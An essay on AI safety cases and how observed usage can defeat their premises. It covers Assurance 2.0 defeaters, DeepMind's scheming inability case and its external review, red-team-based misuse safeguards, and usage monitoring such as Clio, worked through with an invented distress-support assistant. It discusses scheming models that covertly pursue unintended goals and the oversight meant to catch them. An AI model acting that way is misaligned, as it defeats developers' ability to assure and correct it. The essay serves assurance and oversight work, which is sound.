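# When newly observed AI usage defeats a safety case

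## Safety cases, their premises and their defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a described deployment. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator reads it before approving or refusing. The argument holds only for the users, tasks, tools and conditions the developer described. Most people who use an AI system after its release have never seen that description and have no reason to keep to it, so the developer may learn months later that many of them use the system in a way nobody considered when writing the argument. Safety engineers call a stated reason to doubt part of such an argument a defeater. Whether a newly found pattern of use provides one depends on what the argument relies on.

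### Where safety cases come from and why AI developers want them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies had long assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its own system as a whole. Safety cases developed as the alternative. They put the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue convincingly that a system is safe enough before it stops being considered unsafe. The defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicle industries have since adopted them.

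Safety cases appeal to AI developers partly because developers have few alternatives. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found no such standard for the most capable general-purpose models, so each developer has to decide how much is enough. A safety case can work without a standard because it commits the developer to an outcome and leaves the method open. In an illustrative sketch for a model open to anyone with a free account, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They expect such models to be used in a broad range of settings, by many people who are free to do what they like. A power station is very different because its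 operators work to procedures.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far developers have moved beyond interest in safety cases. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised the clarity of the argument, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

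Safety cases also have critics, who think they give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby, who both advocate safety cases, raise a deeper difficulty in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They point out that an argument can only include reasons for safety that designers have already put into a system, and that systems based on machine learning may lack the structure that would supply such reasons. This leaves the developer of a language model relying heavily on tests of behaviour, so the strength of the safety case depends greatly on whether the tests resemble actual use.

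### The parts of an Assurance 2.0 argument

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and examining safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the idea that the argument should have a visible structure of claims and evidence to the 1990s. Their method mainly adds stricter limits on what may count as a step in the argument.

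The argument forms a tree. The root is the top claim, the statement about safety that the rest of the argument has to establish. Below it are subclaims, each supported by further subclaims or evidence. Wherever possible, a step should be deductive, meaning that if everything under a claim is true, the claim must be true as well. Ordinary arguments seldom meet that standard because they leave a condition unstated. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to write the condition down as a side-claim and support it like any other claim.

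Barrett and colleagues examine a safety case on cyber misuse whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it: the system would not give attackers who use conventional methods any real help, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. The top claim follows only if every cyber risk falls under one of these subclaims. When an argument splits over hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby want a side-claim that the developer has identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. Subclaims, side-claims, assumptions and evidence are all premises in the sense that the argument relies on them, and losing any one can matter.

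Authors may build the tree from only five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call blocks:

- Concretion replaces a general claim with a more precise one, for instance "acceptably safe" with a numerical limit.
- Substitution passes from a claim about one property or description of the system to a claim about another, on the ground that the one ensures the other.
- Decomposition splits a claim over parts such as components, requirements or hazards.
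- Calculation derives a quantity in a claim from quantities in its subclaims.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a body of evidence to the claim directly above it.

Evidence usually enters a safety case through two blocks, one on top of the other. The lower block, evidence incorporation, supports what Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, call the measured claim, which states what the evidence is. The upper block, a substitution, leads from there to the useful claim, which states what the evidence means. In their aviation example, the measured claim is that testing reached a demanding level of coverage of the program's logic and found no faults, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The step between the two needs to be justified, because the useful claim can be false even when the measured claim is true.

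To judge how well evidence supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from confirmation theory, a branch of the philosophy of probability. It is not enough for the claim to be probable given the evidence. The evidence must also discriminate between the claim and its negation. One standard measure compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

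[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The value approaches 1 for strong evidence, is near 0 for evidence that would look much the same whether or not the claim is true, and is negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether a test has passed. The engineers validated their oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed "a little". Unless the engineers know how those changes affect the oracle, the value is zero and the validation doesn't support the claim. The point also applies to AI systems, where the software may stay the same while the people and tasks around it change.

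### Indefeasible confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for indefeasible confidence, which requires more than a well-supported top claim. The developer must have considered and answered the reasonable doubts so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy. Once the case meets this criterion, developers may stop building it and evaluators may stop probing it.

The criterion allows some doubts to remain. For example, a team may design a spacecraft to survive two simultaneous faults, with good grounds for expecting no more than two, and still wonder what a third would do. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such a doubt if the team has examined its likelihood and consequences, found the risk tolerable or unavoidable, and recorded that judgement in the safety case. A defeater accepted in this way is a residual risk. The criterion excludes doubts that nobody has noticed,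 or that somebody noticed and set aside without a decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a probability to be assigned to a safety case, but only after they have judged the case logically sound. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber-misuse case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in its overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They conjecture that reaching that level for a full case would be harder still, though an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better.

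The criterion's weak spot is the word "credible". New doubts can always be raised, and someone must decide which deserve an answer. For a system with a narrow job, that judgement can rest on long experience of the job. But users of a general assistant keep finding new things to do with it, so its developer can hardly be confident on release day that nothing learned later would change the decision to release it. Indefeasible confidence in such a system is probably best thought of as something the developer has to maintain.

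### Defeaters, from philosophy to engineering

The idea of a defeater is older than its use in engineering. John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, credits H. L. A. Hart with introducing the word "defeasible" into the philosophy of law in 1948, and Roderick Chisholm with first using it in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, also titled *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock then developed Chisholm's idea into a theory of reasons and their defeaters. He started by observing that most good reasoning is not deductive. For example, someone may believe a wall is grey because it looks grey, then give up that belief on noticing how dim the light is.

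Pollock recognised two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion false. Someone who has seen only white swans and infers that all swans are white must give up that conclusion on seeing a black one. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason for believing the conclusion. Suppose an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning removes the reason for taking Herbert's word, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, because he may have been right by accident.

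John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied these notions to assurance, starting with their 2012 technical report, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They combined these notions with eliminative induction, Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one establishes a theory by ruling out the reasons why it might be false. On this view, a successful test counts as support only because it removes a doubt. They also treated undermining defeaters, which attack evidence, as a separate category.

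Their worked example, from 2013, concerns the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a set of logs with no user errors in them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, attach defeaters of all three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. Experts might examine the keypad and find markings that users could misread.
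- An undermining defeater is a reason to think that evidence is unreliable. The logs might be inaccurate.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that an inference fails although its premises are true. The logs might be accurate and free of errors, but come from an atypical population of users.

The map of this argument contains six doubts at its lowest level, and the authors count four as eliminated. They write this as 4|6, read as "four out of six" and not as a fraction. They call it a Baconian probability, a count of the doubts removed, which has little or nothing to do with how probable the claim is in the ordinary sense. The two remaining doubts are that the users or the conditions of use were atypical. So even for a keypad, the hard part was showing that people in the field would behave like people in the trial.

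Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the search for defeaters but not the score. In a finished Assurance 2.0 case, someone has resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a defeater is handled. It may point at any element of the argument, and it may begin as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates it, it is only a doubt. Investigation produces a small argument that either sustains the defeater by showing that it is true or refutes it by showing that it is false. If the defeater is sustained, the developer must change the argument, and possibly the system, unless the flaw is slight enough to accept. Until the developer resolves or accepts the defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, neither shown true nor shown false,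 and the case stays open.

The same report compares a defeater of an argument to a hazard of a system. The comparison is helpful if readers don't confuse the two. A hazard is something in the world that could hurt people, whereas a defeater is a reason to stop relying on part of an argument, and the fault it exposes may be only in the paperwork. A hazard can also be a defeater. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the presence of a hazard as an example of something that would contradict a claim that a system is safe.

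The review of DeepMind's safety case contains a good AI example of a rebutted premise. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need, among other things, the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, since people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because the reviewers had set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, which Knight Capital's loss does not reach. One such event is enough to rebut the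 claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it does not show how easily a model could do the same on purpose.

Papers classify defeaters differently, which can confuse readers who compare them. Pollock names only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, with no undermining kind. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto does the same and classes all inadequate evidence as undercutting, including the oracle that engineers had validated on an earlier version. Goodenough and colleagues class a very similar fault, a design review of something other than the current design, as undermining. Bloomfield and Rushby's fuller report uses the three-way division by target (claim, argument step or evidence), as does *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2024).

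Side-claims blur the division further. In the keypad argument, Goodenough and colleagues move from "we have dealt with all the design errors we identified" to "we have dealt with the design errors", and they undercut that step by raising the possibility that somebody missed an error. In Assurance 2.0, the argument would include "we have identified all the design errors" as a side-claim, so the same doubt would deny a claim and count as rebutting. The label therefore depends in part on how much of the reasoning the author wrote down, and it is more useful to know which premise a defeater attacks than what to call it.

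### An invented example: an assistant and people in distress

A small invented case shows how the parts fit together. A company offers a general-purpose assistant, and some of the people who talk to it are in distress. Its safety case for these people contains the following claims:

- Top claim: the assistant is acceptably safe for people in distress.
- H1: the assistant gives a seriously harmful reply in at most 1 of 500 such conversations.
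- H2: the assistant refers people in acute danger to human help.
- S0: the hazards behind H1 and H2 are the only ones that matter.
- S1: the tests represent deployment.

H1 and H2 are hazard claims, each stating that the company has one hazard under control. A decomposition block joins them to the top claim, with S0 as its side-claim. Without S0, the top claim would not follow deductively from H1 and H2, because an assistant could satisfy both and still harm people in another way.

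H1 is based on tests in which the assistant gave no seriously harmful reply in 3,000 conversations of up to 20 turns each. That result is the measured claim, and replacing it with H1, the useful claim, requires S1.

The tests are strong evidence that the failure rate is within the limit, provided the test conversations are a fair sample of the conversations people really have. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 500, the chance of 3,000 independent conversations without a failure would be (499/500)^3000, or about 0.25%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, well within the limit, the chance would be about 55%. These two figures give a confirmation measure of about 0.99, close to its maximum. S1 is the premise that permits treating the test conversations as a fair sample, and more tests of the same kind would not support S1.

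The reviewers find no unresolved defeater, the company approves the case, and the assistant goes into service. Some time later two observations come in:

- O: 2% of distress conversations run past 200 turns, ten times the length of the longest test.
- P: users have the assistant write messages to their former partners.

O bears on S1 and P bears on S0, but so far both are only facts about use, and nobody has stated why either should make anyone doubt a premise. The case is therefore still closed on paper. By Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion, though, the company's position is already weaker than it appears there, because confidence is no longer indefeasible once there may be doubts that nobody has consciously addressed.

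## Recording the use a safety case depends on

Observation O, that 2% of distress conversations run past 200 turns, ought to count against the company's safety case, but it does not clearly contradict any part of the case. One engineer might read S1, the claim that the tests represent deployment, as covering the length of conversations, while another might read it as covering only their topics. Both readings are reasonable because nobody defined "represent". Observed use can contradict a premise only if the premise is specific enough to be wrong, so the company first has to work out what its argument assumes about use.

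### Extracting the assumptions

In their templates for safety cases on autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat any claim asserted without justification as an assumption. Unsupported claims are therefore an obvious place to look for assumptions. They also say they often leave side-claims out of an outline to keep it short, although a real safety case would need them. A step without a side-claim probably hides an assumption too.

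The evidence usually reveals more assumptions about use. Every test involved certain people doing certain tasks for a certain time with certain tools. Applying the results to real use assumes that it is similar in these respects, or that the differences are harmless. Assumptions about scale are easier to miss because they don't belong to any single test. Judging a failure rate acceptable involves an assumption about how many people will use the system, since the same rate harms more people when more people use it.

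A reviewer can therefore ask of the case who uses the system, for what, for how long, with which tools and at what scale. The answers should come from test records, not usage logs. Otherwise the company would only be describing what its users already do, and nothing in the logs could contradict the description.

Each answer also needs a limit. In the invented example, the company can derive most of its limits from H1, which allows a seriously harmful reply in 1 of 500 conversations. The 3,000 test conversations without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 1,000 in conversations like those tested. Let q be the share of real conversations that are unlike the tests. The company knows nothing about these, so it assumes the worst, that every one of them contains a seriously harmful reply. H1 then holds as long as

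(1 − q) × 0.001 + q ≤ 0.002

which means that q can be at most about 1 in 1,000. Conversations can depart from the tests in who the user is, what the user wants, how long the exchange lasts and which tools the assistant uses. The company divides the allowance equally among these four and gets 1 in 4,000 for each. The limit on scale comes from the top claim. At 10,000 distress conversations a month, H1 permits up to 20 seriously harmful replies a month. The company judged that acceptable, but it never considered whether 200 would be.

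| Line | Assumption about distress conversations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| U1: who | The users are adults | At most 1 in 4,000 come from accounts that an age check puts under 18 |
| U2: for what | Users want to talk or want advice on coping | At most 1 in 4,000 include a question about medication |
| U3: how long | A conversation has no more than 20 turns | At most 1 in 4,000 run longer |
| U4: tools | The assistant has no web search and no memory of earlier conversations | At most 1 in 4,000 involve either |
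| U5: scale | Volume stays within what the company planned for | At most 10,000 a month |

O now plainly breaches U3, because 2% is 80 times its limit. That limit is strict, and the company could justify a looser one with some evidence about longer conversations. P, the observation that users have the assistant write messages to their former partners, breaches none of the five lines. Nobody who wrote those lines was thinking about people outside the conversation.

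### Operational design domains and UL 4600

Developers of automated driving routinely write down limits of this kind. They call the conditions in which a driving system should work its operational design domain. The usual definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers the environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. For instance, a firm might confine its driverless taxis to the mapped streets of one city and keep them off the road in snow. Nobody can list every situation that could arise even within these limits, so testers aim to cover the essential ones.

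The list of conditions is hard to complete. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on it for years. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list the factors they have found relevant to validating an autonomous vehicle. They concede that any such list is unlikely to be complete, and offer theirs as the start of a public master list so that developers at least don't overlook factors others already know about. Even a complete list would leave open what happens when a vehicle leaves its domain. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what handles such a departure, and who or what prevents misuse.

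UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators to notice departures from what the safety case assumes. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), these indicators link the safety case to operational data so that engineers can detect precautions that looked sound at the design stage but may not be working. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. They give the example of a camera that misses 1% of what it should detect. That figure alone is not an indicator, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives. Ride smoothness is also not an indicator unless a safety claim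 depends on it.

If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, Koopman and Kane consider the associated claim falsified. Whoever wrote the safety case overlooked a way the claim could fail, or made an assumption that holds less well in the real world than it seemed to, and must now update the argument. "Falsified" is the right word for a claim that only restates the measurement, as U3 does, but it is too strong for S1, because long conversations might turn out to be as safe as short ones, and then the tests would represent deployment well enough. The breach gives the company a reason to doubt S1, which it must then investigate.

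Small numbers can also mislead. Koopman and Kane imagine a developer that allows for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. If one car has such an incident, the developer must check the whole fleet's record to tell whether the claim has failed. The assistant's limits raise the same problem. With 10,000 distress conversations a month, U3 allows an average of 2.5 that run past 20 turns. Even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, four or more would occur by chance in roughly one month in four. O amounts to about 200 conversations a month, which is too many to attribute to chance.

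### Why a general-purpose assistant has no such domain

Unlike a driverless taxi, a general-purpose assistant will attempt almost any task a user describes. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concluded that general models have so many applications that their risk is intractable to evaluate unless somebody defines an operating envelope. She proposed borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving and assessing risk within a selected application.

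The company has done something like this by writing a separate argument for people in distress. But users don't say which application their conversation belongs to. Someone may ask for help with a tax form and mention half an hour later that they can't go on. The company has to decide whether that counts as a distress conversation before it can apply any of the five limits, and if its software misses many such conversations, every share it calculates will be inaccurate.

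Developers can enforce some boundaries. If the company ended every distress conversation at turn 20 and switched off memory and web search, U3 and U4 would always hold. (Cutting off a person in distress would create another hazard, so the company might be wise not to.) It is much harder to restrict what people want from the assistant. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, is more optimistic about certified domains. It describes a robot that can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy forbids it to do so at certain hours. Software estimates the state of the robot's surroundings from sensor data and limits its plan to what the domain permits. Every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses outside it.

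The proposal is convincing for corridors and hours, which software can check. No sensor can establish why a person wants help with a message, and the person may not know either. So the developer of an assistant can limit conversation length, tools and volume of use, but has to monitor what people use it for.

### Environment and duration in DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind's scheming safety case concerned the company's own use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should be easier to describe than use by the public. The outside reviewers still found that the description had too little detail to assess.

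The six reviewers followed Assurance 2.0 and spent about four person-months on the review. Each first read the safety case alone and noted doubts, and this stage revealed most of the serious problems. Together they then examined the case's scope and purpose, modelled the system and identified four ways the system could cause severe harm. They weighed the evidence, searched for counter-examples and finally wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that an important part of DeepMind's reasoning was unjustified. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end.

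DeepMind limited its safety case to "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that this left open which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. If it meant all of Google, there would be many more routes to severe harm.

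The system's boundary was also unclear. The reviewers describe a realistic deployment as having eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the work. They say DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of these, the language model. During use, a model can get information about its circumstances from memory and tools, so testing it without them may underestimate how much information it would have once deployed.

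The reviewers were also dissatisfied with how long the safety case was meant to last. DeepMind extended it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, a limit the reviewers called informal because it wasn't based on anything measurable. During those months DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking, since a model that understands its situation is more useful. The reviewers therefore asked for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would make the safety case invalid. For a case in operational use, they also wanted the developer to set triggers for re-evaluation, get operational data to the people who maintain the case, and specify the conditions under which it no longer holds.

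These criticisms apply to what DeepMind published. The company may have had fuller internal records, but an outsider who learned of a new internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had nothing to compare it with.

The reviewers' suggestions cover changes in the model better than changes in how people use it. Their examples of triggers are model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment and new intelligence about threats. Only a change in scope directly concerns use, and the developer normally makes that decision. If users gradually developed a new habit, it would set off none of these triggers. The operational data the reviewers mention are odd behaviour by the model, near misses and shifts in evaluation results, so the developer might discover the habit only after something had nearly gone wrong.

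### A risk estimate that continues after release

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what a developer could do to keep an argument current. The group, which includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote the case for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold T. The yearly risk is

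a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The assistant's contribution is the difference between this quantity with the assistant and without it.

To estimate the effect of the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to try to get harmful requests past them and records how long each request takes. Attackers who spend time evading safeguards have less time for the attack itself, so effective safeguards lower p(t). The red team continues after release and can look for new methods on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. If the risk is forecast to rise above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

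Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily but tested it in a simulation. When a method that defeated all the safeguards suddenly appeared, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's attempt is slow. They accept that a month would be too long for harms an attacker could cause in days.

Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a continuous signal of risk during deployment. The signal comes mainly from a red team, people the developer pays to attack the system, and ordinary usage logs contribute little. It can therefore miss a change in a, the number of attempts per year, even though the risk is proportional to a. If twice as many people began making attempts, the assistant's contribution to the risk would double while the red team's results stayed the same. Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate a, and their model assumes that it is fixed. They acknowledge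 that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution.

The claim that the red team's requests represent what real users would ask also rests on expert judgement. But both assumptions are explicit, so a developer who found signs of more attempts than assumed, or of different requests, would know which part of the argument to question. DeepMind's reviewers had no such record of assumed use.

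### What triggers set in advance can miss

Even a thorough developer can record only what someone has thought of. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting defeaters, argues that existing schemes for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and do not cope with changes of context. The paper takes this point from an earlier literature review and does not test any monitoring scheme. The invented example fits this objection. U3 catches O because somebody thought about length, but P passes unnoticed, and software that sorts conversations by purpose might well classify it as advice on coping.

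The natural reply is to add a trigger for unforeseen uses. Suppose a company employee reads 300 randomly chosen distress conversations each month. When a kind of use not covered by the safety case appears twice, the employee must record it as a doubt about S0, the claim that the argument covers every hazard that matters. If 1% of distress conversations involve messages to former partners, the chance of seeing at least two in a given month is about 80%, so the company would probably learn of the practice quickly. If the share is 0.1%, the monthly chance is below 4%. With a running tally, however, the chance of at least two sightings rises to about 87% over a year's 3,600 conversations.

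This catch-all trigger works only if the reader recognises that a message to a former partner is a new kind of use and not just another request for advice. It may also go off too often, and a team that has to record a doubt for every harmless new use may stop taking the doubts seriously. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case list alert fatigue as one of the predictable ways human oversight fails. The company can limit the burden by asking for only a brief first look at each new use, but somebody still has to do it carefully.

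Other changes leave no trace in the conversations. Suppose the crisis line behind H2 stopped answering at night. The assistant would keep referring people in acute danger to it, and the transcripts would look the same. Neither the five limits nor the monthly reading would reveal that the referrals had become useless. With a fixed expiry date, someone would at least have to ask whether the crisis line still answers. DeepMind's four-month limit was informal, but such a limit has the advantage of running out whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

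## Turning an observed usage pattern into a stated defeater

An employee who reads 300 distress conversations a month may form only an impression that people use the assistant differently from how the testers did. That is enough to start an inquiry, but nobody can check an impression against a safety case. The company has to find out what people do differently and how many of them do it, then explain why this casts doubt on a particular premise.

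### Where evidence of use comes from

Most of the evidence is in the developer's own conversation logs, which are too large for people to read and often too private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic has its language models read them instead. The system records attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and number of turns, and groups conversations on similar topics. It then has a model write a title and summary for each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Analysts don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so Clio is more likely than any list of limits to reveal something like P, the messages to former partners. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics were known, it reproduced the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably harder to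 sort.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Suppose 1% of the assistant's conversations involve people in distress, and 1% of those involve messages to former partners. A run of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten of these, so Clio would discard the group. Reaching 50 would take about 500,000 conversations, which would cost roughly $250 at Tamkin and colleagues' estimate of $48.81 per 100,000. The minimum is therefore a small obstacle for a developer with plenty of logs. For safety investigations, Anthropic also drops the minimum and can trace results to individual accounts.

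Outsiders see only what developers publish, and other companies are just as careful about privacy. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time, reports only aggregates over more than 200 users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies Google's Urania system to requests for image generation and editing. Urania relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output barely depends on any one person's data. All these safeguards tend to hide uncommon patterns of use.

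Larger samples don't remove every limitation. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour absent or establish what a user intends, and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also covers only the conversation. The company's logs can show that the assistant wrote a message to someone's former partner, but not whether the user sent it or whether it frightened the recipient.

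A developer with few logs of its own might use published studies of other products, but the figures may not apply to its own product. Tamkin and colleagues compared a million conversations on Claude.ai with two public collections. Coding made up 15–25% of each, but one public collection had many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had many conversations in which people tested a model's limits. The Claude.ai figures also leave out business customers. Such a study can be a good reason for a developer to examine its own logs, but it is weak evidence of what they contain.

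Incident reports show that something happened at least once, but seldom how often. Whether one occurrence is enough to rebut a claim depends on the claim. The CrowdStrike accident was enough to rebut a premise of DeepMind's safety case. One seriously harmful reply from the assistant would not rebut H1, which allows up to 20 a month. But if the report showed that the reply came at turn 240 of a conversation, the company would have a reason to doubt S1, the claim that the tests represent deployment.

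Threat reports, in which developers describe deliberate abuse of their systems, are most useful for learning about methods. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Developers can report only the abuse they catch, and they choose what to publish. The company would also learn little about O or P from threat reports, since most of the people involved are probably not trying to abuse anything.

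### From a vague doubt to a precise defeater

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) uses a car's adaptive cruise control to illustrate the difference between a vague and a precise defeater. The vague one is the worry that some unconsidered factor might undermine some claim, while the precise one is the objection that the safety case never considers wrong inputs from the sensors. An engineer can investigate the precise defeater because it specifies the problem, the claim it threatens, and the reason it matters, which is that the test objectives may be incomplete.

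The company can bring its doubt about long conversations to this standard in four steps:

1. People seem to use the assistant differently from what we expected.
2. Some people in distress talk to it for much longer than our testers did.
3. In one month, 200 of 10,000 distress conversations ran past 200 turns, and no test ran past 20.
4. S1 may be false, because 2% of distress conversations run past 200 turns, no test ran past 20, and the assistant may be more likely to give a seriously harmful reply late in a long conversation.

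Only the last version is a defeater. The figures alone establish that real use differs from the tests, which it does in countless ways. For example, perhaps 2% of people in distress also type without capital letters, which the testers never did. Nobody has a reason to think that this makes the assistant more dangerous, so it casts no doubt on S1. There is a plausible reason to think that length does, and the company doesn't have to prove it before recording the defeater. The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so a credible reason for doubt is enough to require an answer.

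Writing the defeater down also shows that the observation is incomplete. The limit in U3 is 20 turns, but O includes only conversations that run past 200. The share that exceeds the limit is therefore at least 2%, and it may be far larger. The company should also count conversations of 21 to 200 turns.

A checklist may help an engineer who has noticed something odd and cannot say what it threatens. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers and sorted them into seven categories:

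- logical fallacies
- contextual defeaters, such as human error or unexpected weather
- defeaters of evidence validity, such as inadequate tests or data that have gone out of date
- missing, wrong or outdated requirements
- structural weaknesses, such as the lack of a backup
- malicious acts
- uncertainty, including risks nobody has yet identified

O belongs with the defeaters of evidence validity. One example in that category is a test of a drone's maximum wind speed that left out turbulent wind, much as the company's tests left out long conversations. P, which bears on S0, is harder to classify. The taxonomy lists incorrect use under human error, but someone who asks for help with a message to a former partner hasn't made an error. The closest entry is probably a missing requirement. The categories come from a small sample of arguments about physical systems such as drones, whose users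 have less freedom to invent new purposes. The researchers have not yet tested the taxonomy with the people it is meant for.

### Challenging the observation

The claim that 2% of distress conversations run past 200 turns needs its own supporting argument. In one month, the company's software classed 10,000 conversations as distress conversations, and 200 of them ran past 200 turns. The useful claim is that about 2% of distress conversations generally run that long. Inferring this from the month's count assumes that chance did not distort the count, that the software recognises distress, that the logs cover all customers and that the month was typical. Anyone who wants to refute the defeater can challenge these assumptions.

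Chance matters least. If the conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0027

or about 0.3 percentage points either way. They may not be independent, because the same people may return. If 40 people had five long conversations each, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

Classifier error matters more. Software can count turns exactly, but recognising distress takes judgement. Suppose the company checks a sample of conversations longer than 200 turns by hand. It finds that 80% of those the software flagged as distress really were (the software's precision), and that the software flagged only 60% of the real ones (its recall), often because the person mentioned the distress late. Then 160 of the 200 flagged conversations are genuine, and they are 60% of the true number:

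200 × 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 267

If the overall total of 10,000 is about right, the true share is nearer 2.7%. But if the software had the same precision and recall at every length, the total would need the same correction and the share would stay at 2%. The company therefore has to measure the errors for long conversations separately.

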